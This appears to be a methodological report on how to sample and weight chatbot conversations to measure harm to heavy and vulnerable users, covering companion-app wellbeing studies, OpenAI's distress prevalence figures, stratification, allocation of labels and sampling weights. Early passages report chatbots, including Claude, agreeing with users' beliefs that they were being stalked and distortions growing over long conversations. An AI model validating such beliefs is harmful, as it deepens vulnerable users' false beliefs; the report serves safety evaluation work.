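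The summaries of severe cases describe long conversations. In one group, where Claude agreed that users were being stalked or watched, conversations typically ran to 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In most groups involving distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Long conversations may simply give a classifier more chances to find something, so an evaluator would need failure rates at different lengths before treating length itself as a risk factor.

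Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed some regret. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

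People choose whether to leave a rating, and they might have liked a more careful reply just as much. Even so, a provider should not take high satisfaction among heavy users as evidence that the model is safe for them. Approval can also affect training through a preference model, which learns to predict the replies people favour. When the researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts, using it to select replies had little effect on how common disempowering replies were.

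### Mixed results from companion apps

People use companion apps for longer and for more personal purposes than the trial participants used ChatGPT, so an effect of heavy use should be easier to find there. The evidence is mixed. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users. Loneliness had a correlation of only 0.101 with session length and no significant correlation with how often people used the apps. Personality and the size of a person's social circle were more informative about loneliness. The researchers sorted users into seven types, some of whom seemed to gain social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated.

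Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* that more intense use went with higher wellbeing among 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Their intensity scale measures how far chatbots are part of someone's daily life, which is not quite the same as hours of use. A one-point rise in intensity went with a 0.30-point rise in wellbeing for most users, but with almost no change (−0.01) for the 12% who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. Companionship users also had lower wellbeing to begin with.

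This suggests that an evaluator should ask why people use a chatbot before treating all heavy users alike. But the finding is fragile. When the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots, the link between intensity and wellbeing was about the same for companionship users and other users. Chat histories from 237 participants showed no clear link between the two.

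The team surveyed some Character.AI users again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). How intensely people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing at the follow-up. People who were still heavily engaged a year later did have lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

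Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and heavier users were less likely to do so. A rise of one standard deviation in starting intensity was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't recover what happened to people who left for reasons the first survey did not record. A study like this can easily lose the heavy users whose outcomes an evaluator most wants to know.

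Other studies report benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Sahandi and Banks found that people with closer bonds to a chatbot felt considerably more cared for and connected, although their general loneliness differed only slightly. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that found both a benefit and a harm. An evaluator who measured only loneliness could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about an app from one who measured only time with friends.

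### Whether heavy use causes the harm

Like the Raine case, these studies don't show whether heavy use makes people worse off or distress leads to heavy use (reverse causation). Something else, such as divorce or job loss, could also increase both chatbot use and distress.

The best evidence on whether social chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse comes from Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months and found some support for both directions. An increase in social chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and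 Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Because the two directions depend on different measures, the study doesn't show which is stronger.

The effect may also extend well beyond the heaviest users. Even small increases in chatbot use affected loneliness in this study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. If that holds up, it would strengthen the case for measuring ordinary users too.

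Self-selection in the ChatGPT platform data could make it look as though voice makes people more emotional. Voice conversations on the platform triggered most of the emotional classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Self-selection could also affect how many hours people spend on ChatGPT, and the trial participants who socialised least at the start went on to use it slightly more.

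Some trials come closer to testing the effect of use itself, though only at low doses. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion app Replika for three weeks or to do a control activity without AI. Among the 183 participants, chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is some evidence that moderate use has no large average effect, but a trial this small could have missed serious harm to one in a hundred people.

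In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a personal relationship. Models that sought relationships did not measurably change people's emotional or social health compared with more distant ones. Participants assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to politics.

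Kirk and colleagues also compared the month of conversations with a single conversation, using a separate group of 1,506 people. The comparison is not a good test of heavy use, because they did not assign people to the two groups at random and even the month-long group talked for less than an hour a week.

The trial found a possible early sign of dependence in about 23% of participants, who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking models instead of the distant ones, roughly one more person developed this pattern. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and most people who show it may be well. But the effect appeared in members of the public who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. If even a small fraction of them went on to have serious problems, light users could account for more of those problems than heavy users, because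 there are so many more light users.

A stronger test would randomly assign a daily limit to some willing heavy users and compare them with the rest. It would show whether cutting back helps people who already use a chatbot for hours. Researchers could not ethically run the opposite experiment by assigning vulnerable people to four hours of chatbot use a day.

### Heavy use as a marker

An evaluator does not have to settle whether heavy use causes harm before sampling heavy users more closely. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are in serious distress. Each distressed user has a 1% chance of coming to harm, however much they use the chatbot, and the other users have none. Heavy users make up 20% of the distressed group and 1% of everyone else.

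| Group | Distressed users | Other users | Total users | Expected cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 400 | 980 | 1,380 | 4 |
| Ordinary users | 1,600 | 97,020 | 98,620 | 16 |
| All | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 20 |

In this example, heavy users come to harm about 18 times as often as ordinary users, but heavy use causes none of the harm, so limiting their hours would prevent none of the 20 cases. Heavy use is still a useful marker of distress. A reviewer who examined all 1,380 heavy users would expect to find four cases, compared with about 0.3 on average in a random sample of the same size.

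There is some evidence that heavy use can serve as a marker of this kind. Kirk and colleagues estimate that heavy AI users in the British sample were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Most people who do this are not in crisis, but if a model handles crises badly, that failure is more likely to occur among them.

A failure rate measured among heavy users is useful even if their distress came before their heavy use, because the provider can learn from it how the model responds to these users.

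The causal question matters more when the provider decides what to do about a high rate. If long use itself causes harm, time limits or a less engaging voice might help. If it is only a marker of risk, the provider should focus on how the model responds to distress, including that of the 16 people in the table who would never appear in a sample of heavy users.

A marker can also stop working once a provider acts on it. If the service in this example capped daily use, the 400 distressed heavy users would become ordinary users by message count. The heavy-use stratum would look safer or disappear, but the expected number of people harmed would still be 20.

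## Choosing what to count and whom to sample

An evaluator who decides to look more closely at heavy users still has to choose whether to sample messages, conversations or users. Heavy use makes up a different share of the same traffic depending on which of these is counted.

### Messages, conversations and users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were on ChatGPT, as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

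| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |

The two suicide percentages use different definitions. The 0.15% of users includes only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A message saying that everyone would be better off without the sender could count towards the share of messages without its sender counting towards the share of users. The share of users would presumably be higher under the broader definition, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how many suicidal messages each person sends.

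For psychosis and attachment the definitions match, so dividing the share of messages by the share of users is more useful. The result equals the number of flagged messages per flagged user, divided by the number of messages an average user sends. For psychosis or mania, the result is about one seventh. If the average user sent 21 messages a week, a user with these signs would have sent about three that showed them. OpenAI rounded its percentages, so the true ratio could be anywhere from one fifteenth to just under a quarter. But it suggests that a reviewer who draws one message at random from such a user's week will probably see none of these signs.

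The three rows also overlap, because some users show more than one sign. The share of users with at least one sign is therefore between 0.15%, the highest figure in any row, and 0.37%, the sum of all three. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time to convert the percentages into 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Allowing for overlap, the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

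These appear to be OpenAI's latest published percentages for users as a whole, but the number of users has grown since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February, and its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave a figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October 2026, without stating a period. Multiplying the old 0.15% by 900 million gives 1.35 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning. This is a guess, since the model and its users have both changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with its first ones, because its definitions and methods would keep changing.

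Heavy users make up a larger share of a sample when an evaluator draws messages rather than users. Suppose a service has 1,000 users in a week, of whom 990 send 10 messages each and 10 send 1,000 each. The heavy users are 1% of users but send 10,000 of the 19,900 messages, or just over half. A random sample of 100 messages will include about 50 from heavy users, while a random sample of 100 users will include one heavy user on average and has a 35% chance of including none.

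Sampling messages therefore favours heavy use without anyone needing to define it. But the 50 messages all come from the same ten people, so they are weak evidence about heavy users in general. Sampling messages also makes light users harder to find. A teenager who sends one message about fasting is a thousandth as likely as a heavy user to be selected on each draw.

A rate over messages also doesn't show how failures are spread among people. If the model gives 100 unsafe replies in that week, they may go to 100 different users or all to one. The rate per message is the same, but the share of users affected is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

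OpenAI's method for predicting a model's behaviour before release samples long conversations more often than short ones. Williams and colleagues, who report misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, draw user messages uniformly, so a conversation with 100 user messages is 100 times as likely to contribute as one with a single message. Suppose that in the invented population of a million conversations, ordinary conversations have three exchanges each and heavy-use conversations have 100. Heavy use is then 0.5% of conversations but about 14% of exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would include about 1,400 from heavy use, while a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 50 heavy-use conversations.

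Counting replies instead of conversations also changes how dangerous heavy use appears. Heavy-use conversations fail 200 times as often as ordinary ones. If each failed conversation contains one unsafe reply, then one reply in 5,000 is unsafe in heavy use and one in 30,000 in ordinary use, a ratio of six. Most of the gap between the conversation rates comes from the extra replies in a long conversation, each of which is another chance to fail. An evaluator should use the ratio of six to judge whether the model itself behaves worse in heavy use, while the ratio of 200 is closer to the extra risk a person takes on by having such a conversation.

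Labelling errors accumulate with length in the same way. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and one flag is enough to mark a conversation, it will wrongly mark about 0.3% of three-message conversations and 9.5% of 100-message ones. Phang and colleagues warn of this bias in their own classifiers for emotional cues. They reported results from their 28-day trial per conversation, while the trial's full report gave them per message, so the two papers' rates for the same participants can't be compared directly.

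### Weeks and months

The weekly share of users with warning signs cannot show whether a user's problem is getting worse. Adam Raine would have counted as one user each week, even as his flagged messages allegedly multiplied. To detect escalation, an evaluator needs a rate over a longer period, such as the share of users whose flagged messages at least doubled in two months.

A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people a problem affects in a year. If a service has the same million users every week and 0.15% of them show a warning sign each week, between 1,500 and 78,000 people could show it over the year, depending on how often it recurs in the same people.

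Samples drawn from one week's users also leave out most occasional users. Suppose 1,000 people use a service every week and another 1,000 use it one week in ten. A typical week has 1,000 regular users and about 100 occasional ones, so the regulars make up 91% of the week's users but only half of the year's. An evaluator can correct for this by sampling from everyone who used the service in the past year, though the sample will then include people who have since left.

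Published figures on heavy use do not always give the period they cover. OpenAI's first report on teenage users found that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The article does not specify whether the 2% is the share who do so on a typical day or the share who have ever done so. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours on a given day, they would account for at least 12% of teenagers' total time on it that day. Their share of total time would be far smaller if they had done so only once in two months.

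The same report gives another rate, this time over teenagers' conversations in which a break reminder appeared. In nearly half of them, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Teenagers who stay on for hours see more reminders, so they count for more in this figure than those who saw only one. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, it's also unclear how many of these conversations would have ended anyway.

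For a safety judgement, it makes most sense to sample users first and then several conversations from each. The evaluator can then calculate rates over users, conversations and messages from the same labels, as long as they record each conversation's chance of selection. A provider whose data has no user identifiers can't sample this way.

### Random samples and strata

In a simple random sample, every unit has the same chance of selection. The evaluator does not have to guess where failures will occur, so the sample can include a kind of failure that nobody expected. But simple random sampling finds rare failures very slowly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest that future versions of their method use stratified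 sampling, drawing more of the sample from where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the resulting bias.

In a stratified sample, the evaluator decides how many units to draw from each stratum. Oversampling a stratum means giving it a larger share of the sample than it has of the traffic. The evaluator can then study that stratum in detail, but has to reweight the results before quoting a rate for all use.

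Strata based on amount of use are the easiest to build, because a provider already counts messages and active days, and a program can sort accounts by these numbers without anyone reading a conversation. But light users in danger stay in the ordinary stratum, as Mathias Habib may have done. Strata based on signs of vulnerability would match the people at risk more closely, but the provider has to infer those signs, and every missed sign puts a vulnerable person in the wrong group.

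Age is probably the most practical sign to start with. ChatGPT automatically moves a user to its teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI therefore already has a label that could define a stratum. Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults would be sampled as adults, so an evaluator would also need to know how often that happens.

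Earlier flags for self-harm or delusional content are another possible sign, but they take time to build up. The non-profit Common Sense Media used more than a dozen test accounts to check ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Geo News reports that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI disputed the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough.

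Whoever is right about the alerts, a stratum that requires weeks of history would also miss a new user in crisis on their first evening. The unflagged stratum therefore needs a random sample large enough to show what the flags miss.

Strata work best when they combine level of use with vulnerability. Two levels of use and a yes-or-no sign of vulnerability give four strata, and a teenager who sends one message is grouped with light users who have a known risk. The number of strata grows quickly, though. Four levels of use, two age groups and a yes-or-no record of earlier flags make 16, so a budget of 10,000 labels allows 625 for each, and some strata may contain too few people to fill their share. A better start is a few strata whose results would each change a decision, such as all minors, flagged adults, unflagged heavy users and everyone else.

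### Setting the cut-offs

Any line between ordinary and heavy use is partly arbitrary, but some are easier to defend. OpenAI already shows teenagers a break reminder after they use ChatGPT for 90 minutes within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). An evaluator could count everyone who reaches that threshold as a heavy user. The data should already exist, and the rule is public, so outsiders would know what the provider had measured. But nothing suggests that the risk to a user rises at 90 minutes in particular.

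A fixed cut-off for heavy use keeps the same meaning over time, but the group of users above it can change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. Suppose 1% of users are above the cut-off in January, and the model fails in 4% of their conversations. By December another 1% have passed it, mostly people with more work to do, and the model fails in 1% of theirs. If both groups have the same number of conversations, the combined failure rate is 2.5%, down from 4% in January, although the model is just as unsafe for the original group.

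The alternative is a relative cut-off, such as the top 1% of users by hours. This keeps the group's share of users constant, which makes the labelling budget easier to plan. But someone who uses the chatbot for an hour every night can drop out of the heavy-use stratum just because other people start using it more.

Dividing use into several bands, as Hicke and Tomlinson did with active days, helps more than setting a single cut-off. An evaluator can then see where the failure rate begins to rise, and can regroup the same labels later if usage shifts. The evaluator should set the bands before seeing any labels, because someone who sets them afterwards can pick the cut-offs that make heavy use look safest.

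The evaluator also has to choose whether to measure use in minutes or messages. In their trial, Phang and colleagues ranked participants by time rather than message count, because people typing may put several questions into one message, while people speaking tend to ask them one at a time. A cut-off of 100 messages a day would therefore select more voice users than text users, even if both groups spent the same amount of time.

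The length of the measurement period also matters. A limit based on a three-month average would miss someone who writes through the night for one week of a manic episode, while a limit based on a single day would pick up many people working to a deadline. A reasonable rule would select anyone who crossed a weekly limit at least once in the past three months. This would include some harmless users, but reading their conversations is a smaller problem than missing the person in the manic episode.

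### Dividing 10,000 labels

After defining the strata, the evaluator has to divide the labelling budget between them. In the invented population, heavy use makes up 0.5% of conversations, and the model fails in 2% of those, compared with 0.01% of ordinary conversations. Suppose the evaluator can pay for 10,000 labels and every label is correct.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true rate because of chance in the sampling. For a stratum with failure rate *p* and *n* labels, it is:

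standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the overall rate, each stratum's squared standard error counts in proportion to the square of its share of traffic, *W*:

overall standard error = √(sum over strata of *W*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Proportional allocation divides labels among strata according to their share of traffic, and equal allocation gives each stratum the same number. Neyman allocation minimizes the overall standard error for a given number of labels. It sets each stratum's labels in proportion to *W* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), so larger strata and those with more variable outcomes get more labels. That product is about 0.00995 for ordinary use and 0.0007 for heavy use, which gives heavy use 6.6% of the labels. The table also includes a compromise with 2,000 heavy-use labels.

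| Allocation | Ordinary labels | Heavy-use labels | Expected heavy-use failures found | Standard error, overall rate (percentage points) | Standard error, heavy-use rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,950 | 50 | 1 | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| Neyman | 9,343 | 657 | 13 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | 8,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.011 | 0.3 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.2 |

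Proportional allocation is hardly better than a simple random sample. It guarantees 50 heavy-use conversations, whereas a random sample would contain roughly 36 to 64. But 50 is too few, because the standard error of the heavy-use rate is as large as the rate itself.

Equal allocation cuts that error to a tenth without making the overall estimate noticeably worse. With proportional allocation, about half of the overall uncertainty comes from having only 50 heavy-use labels. Equal allocation removes almost all of that uncertainty but adds about as much by halving the number of ordinary labels.

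Equal allocation also uses all 5,000 heavy-use conversations in the population, so their rate has no sampling error. The 0.2 points measure how far that rate may differ from the rate in similar future conversations. A provider judging whether a model is safe to keep running needs to know about those future conversations.

Neyman allocation would be the best choice if the overall rate were what mattered, but even its standard error of 0.011 percentage points is more than half of that rate, which is about 0.020%. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate would take hundreds of thousands of labels. Because 10,000 labels can't produce a precise overall rate however they are divided, the evaluator loses little by assigning more of them to heavy use.

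The allocations differ most clearly when the evaluator compares the current model with its replacement, which fails in 2.8% of heavy-use conversations instead of 2%. Suppose the evaluator labels a second sample of the same size and design from the new model. With equal allocation, the 0.8-point gap is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly strong evidence that the new model is worse. With the compromise it is about 1.7 times, and with Neyman allocation it is slightly less than the standard error, so chance could easily explain it. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether heavy use has become more dangerous should choose a nearly equal allocation.

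Neyman allocation also depends on failure rates that the evaluator does not yet know. Evaluators usually estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a pilot of 50 heavy-use conversations has a 36% chance of containing no failures. If the evaluator then enters a failure rate of zero, the formula allocates no labels to heavy use. Setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum prevents this.

These calculations treat each conversation as independent evidence. If 20 people produced all 5,000 heavy-use conversations, the evaluator would have a precise rate for those 20 people but a poor estimate for heavy users in general. When the evaluator can't label every heavy-use conversation, labeling a few from each of many users is therefore better than labeling hundreds from a handful of users.

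### Following the same users over time

Even a well-divided sample shows each user at only one moment. To see whether someone's use is becoming more intense or more worrying, an evaluator has to follow a panel, a fixed group of users whose conversations they measure repeatedly.

The power users in the study by Phang and colleagues formed a panel of this kind. Users joined after one day among the top 1,000 voice users and stayed for the rest of the study even if their use later fell. For each user and each emotional cue, the team calculated the daily share of conversations showing the cue and fitted a straight line through those shares. A rising line meant the cue was becoming more common in that user's conversations.

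Distressed heavy users would therefore stay in the panel even if the provider capped daily use. The evaluator could then check whether they were doing better or had only become harder to detect.

A panel chosen at a peak can also mislead. Many of the top 1,000 users get there on an unusually busy day, so their use will tend to fall afterwards even if nothing in their lives has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An evaluator who introduced a safety feature just after choosing the panel could easily credit the feature with the fall. A comparison group of heavy users who did not get the feature would guard against this.

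A panel of heavy users also starts too late to record how they became heavy users. A panel that admitted Austin Gordon in 2025 would have missed the previous two years. The provider could look back through stored conversations, if its rules allow that, or follow a random group of new users from the start. Following new users requires a large group. If 1% of them eventually become heavy users, a panel of 10,000 would contain about 100 heavy users, and perhaps only a few who came to harm.

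Panels also lose people. For their trend analysis, Phang and colleagues kept only users with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the panel. That is a sensible minimum for fitting a line, but it excludes anyone who used the feature intensely for a week and then stopped. Ideally, a provider would report separately what it knows about those people, including how their last few conversations went.

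### What the records leave out

An evaluator can sample only the conversations that the provider makes available. OpenAI's simulation study, for example, included no temporary chats, API traffic or conversations from users who had opted out. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English. OpenAI's figures on growing use cover only its individual plans.

These gaps matter most where the missing conversations differ from the rest. Someone who is ashamed of what they want to ask may well choose a temporary chat. API traffic includes conversations from companion apps that other companies have built on the same model, and people may use those apps for hours a day. Neither group has to be large to change the result. Suppose 20% of conversations are unavailable, and the model fails in 0.02% of the available ones and 0.1% of the others. The true overall rate is 0.8 × 0.02% plus 0.2 ×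 0.1%, or 0.036%, nearly twice the 0.02% the evaluator would report. Labelling more of the available conversations would make the evaluator's estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

The evaluator can at least give a range for the overall failure rate. If 20% of conversations are missing, they can calculate the rate assuming those conversations fail as often as the rest, five times as often or 20 times as often, and check whether the verdict changes. The provider may also be able to compare simple measures, such as length and time of day, between the available and missing conversations without reading them. If the missing ones are much longer or more often late at night, the assumption that they fail equally often is hard to defend.

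A sample of current users also leaves out people who have stopped using the service. Some lost interest, while others may have left after a frightening conversation, gone into hospital or died. If the model harms people in a way that makes them leave, a sample of this week's users will make it look safer than it is. The evaluator can instead sample people who were active three or six months ago, and read the last conversations of those who left. These conversations often won't explain why someone left, but they will show how the model responded to them.

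Privacy protections can also remove rare patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff having to read conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model describes each cluster. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. The published analysis also left out business customers and customers whose data Anthropic does not retain.

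The minimum number of accounts is a particular problem for studying heavy use. Suppose one person has 500 conversations about a belief that a satellite is sending them messages. These could form a large cluster, but Clio would discard it because it comes from a single account. If Clio instead placed them in a bigger cluster about astronomy, the description would probably not mention the belief. A minimum number of conversations can similarly hide patterns spread across many users. If the minimum were 50, a pattern that occurs once in 50,000 conversations could disappear from the results, because it would appear only about 20 times in a sample of a million.

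This trade-off is reasonable for a public report on how people use a chatbot, since a description of a very small group could identify the people in it. But an evaluator should not treat a pattern's absence from such a report as evidence that it does not occur. For a safety judgement, the provider can search for known dangers directly and count them before it applies the minimum sizes. It can then publish the total without describing individual cases.

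### Linking a person's conversations

Most designs that suit heavy use depend on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. Without this, an evaluator can't sample users, follow a panel or notice a rise in one person's flagged messages.

OpenAI's two studies kept different data. Phang and colleagues linked conversations through internal user identifiers but stored only the classifiers' labels for the study, not the text. Researchers can use this data to see that a user's emotional cues are increasing, but they can't go back and check whether the labels were right. Williams and colleagues worked with the text of conversations after software had removed identifying details and anything linked to an account. A grader can read these conversations but can't tell whether 50 failures happened to 50 people or to one.

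Keeping only labels also makes it harder to measure change over several years. OpenAI expects its definitions of distress to keep developing. If it still has the text, it can relabel old conversations under the new definition and compare them fairly with recent ones. With only the old labels, it couldn't tell whether a change in the rate came from the users, the model or the definition.

The case against linking a person's conversations is also strong. A single conversation may reveal little, but two years of linked conversations can reveal someone's health, sexuality, family and employer, even without a name. A list of users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning would do great damage if it leaked. People who learn that such a list exists may also switch to temporary chats or stop mentioning how they feel, which would hide the conversations the evaluator needs.

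Removing names and publishing only summaries reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that layered protections like Clio's can still leak private details. Such leaks are a greater concern since Anthropic began a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data.

Another argument for keeping some link is that reviewers of a fully anonymous sample cannot get help to a user who is planning suicide. If the provider holds a key that connects the sample to accounts, a separate team could respond. The provider would need to tell users about this in advance, because many would not expect a quality check to lead to a message from the company or a call to a relative.

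A provider can get most of the benefit of linking each user's conversations by doing so only for a random panel of a few thousand users and a larger share of the heavy-use and high-risk strata. It could replace account names with random codes. Software could count messages, flags and changes over time for each code, and reviewers could limit their reading to text whose label needed checking. The provider could delete the text after a fixed period, long enough to relabel it if a definition changed.

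This would still expose people in the high-risk strata to more scrutiny than anyone else, and a leak would hurt them most. The provider should therefore sample only as many of them as it needs to make a sufficiently precise judgement. For example, it has no good reason to collect 5,000 heavy-use labels if 2,000 would be enough.

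## Weighting the sample back to all users

With equal allocation, half of the labelled conversations come from heavy use, which makes up only 0.5% of traffic in the invented population. The 10,000 labelled conversations contain about 100 failures from heavy use and, on average, 0.5 from ordinary use, so the raw failure rate is about 1%. That is about fifty times the true rate of about 0.02%, so the evaluator has to correct for the uneven selection before reporting an overall rate.

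### What each sampled conversation represents

If a conversation had one chance in 199 of selection, there are on average 199 conversations in the traffic for each one like it in the sample. It should therefore count 199 times. This is its sampling weight, one divided by its chance of selection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of the idea in 1952. If *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *p* is a conversation's chance of selection, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is:

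estimated number of failures = sum of *y* / *p* over the sampled conversations

A failure adds 1/*p* to this sum if the sample includes it and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it adds *p* × 1/*p*, or one. The average estimate over many repeated samples therefore equals the true number of failures in the traffic, which makes the estimator unbiased. This requires no assumption about which conversations fail, but the evaluator must know *p* for every sampled conversation, and every conversation in the traffic must have a *p* above zero.

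In the equal-allocation sample, the evaluator labels 5,000 of the 995,000 ordinary conversations, so each has a weight of 199. The sample includes all 5,000 heavy-use conversations, so each has a weight of 1. With an expected 0.5 failures among the sampled ordinary conversations and 100 among the heavy-use ones, the expected estimate is 0.5 × 199 + 100 × 1 = 199.5 failures in a million conversations, which matches the true rate of 0.01995%. Dividing both weights by their average of 100 gives relative weights of 1.99 and 0.01, which equal each stratum's share of the traffic divided by its share of the sample.

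The same rule covers more complicated designs. Suppose a provider samples one user in 100 and then reads up to three conversations from each. If a user had 60 conversations, each one has a selection chance of 1/100 × 3/60, or one in 2,000, and so a weight of 2,000. If a user had only two, each has a weight of 100. If a flagged conversation can enter through either a 1% random sample of all conversations or an independent 50% sample of flagged ones, its *p* is the chance that at least one of them selects it, which is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%.

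To estimate a rate over users, the evaluator gives each sampled user in this design a weight of 100, however many conversations they had. But if the evaluator reads only three of a user's 60 conversations and finds them safe, that is little evidence about the other 57. The estimated share of users with at least one failure will be too low unless the evaluator reads every conversation or adjusts for the unread ones.

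An outside evaluator may receive the sample and its weights without knowing how many conversations there were in total. The sum of the weights is an estimate of that total, and the self-normalized estimator divides by it:

estimated failure rate = (sum of *y* / *p*) / (sum of 1 / *p*)

This version is slightly biased because its numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. In the equal-allocation sample, the weights always add up to 1,000,000, so the two versions give the same answer.

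Importance sampling rests on the same identity. Let P(*x*) be the chance of drawing *x* from the original distribution, Q(*x*) the chance of drawing it under the uneven design, and *f*(*x*) the thing to be averaged, such as whether *x* is a failure. Then:

sum of P(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = sum of Q(*x*) × [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

Q cancels on the right, so the two sides are equal. An evaluator can therefore draw from Q, multiply each result by P/Q and still estimate the average under P. With equal allocation, a draw comes from heavy use with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005, so P/Q for heavy use is 0.01, which is the relative weight. Importance sampling also works when there is no finite list of units to sample from, as with all the replies a model might write to a prompt.

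### Why heavy use needs its own rate

The weights make the overall estimate correct on average, but any single sample can be far off. One ordinary failure counts as much as 199 heavy-use failures and raises the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points, which is as large as the true rate. The table gives the possible results when the sample contains 100 heavy-use failures.

| Ordinary failures in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated overall rate |
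|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.030% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.050% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 0.070% or more |

None of these estimates is close to 0.020%, although their average is. The most likely result is about half the true rate.

The possible replacement has 40 more heavy-use failures than the current model, which would raise its estimated overall failure rate by 0.004 points, a fifth of what a single ordinary failure would add. If the current model's sample happened to contain one ordinary failure and the replacement's contained none, the replacement would appear to fail about half as often overall, even though it is worse in heavy use.

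The heavy-use rate comes from the same labels but avoids this problem because it excludes ordinary failures. An evaluator should therefore report it beside the overall rate, with the number of failures used to calculate each. The weight of 199 corrects only for selection. It doesn't mean that an ordinary failure matters 199 times as much, so the evaluator has to apply any severity weight separately.

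### Extreme weights and missing groups

A weight of 199 is small compared with those some sampling designs produce. Suppose the provider selects conversations according to a risk score, and those with the lowest scores have a one in 100,000 chance of selection. If one of them enters the sample and is a failure, it counts as 100,000 failures, and the estimated overall rate jumps by 10 percentage points. The estimator is still unbiased, because most samples contain no such conversation and give a slightly low estimate. But a provider usually draws only one sample, so these errors don't average out.

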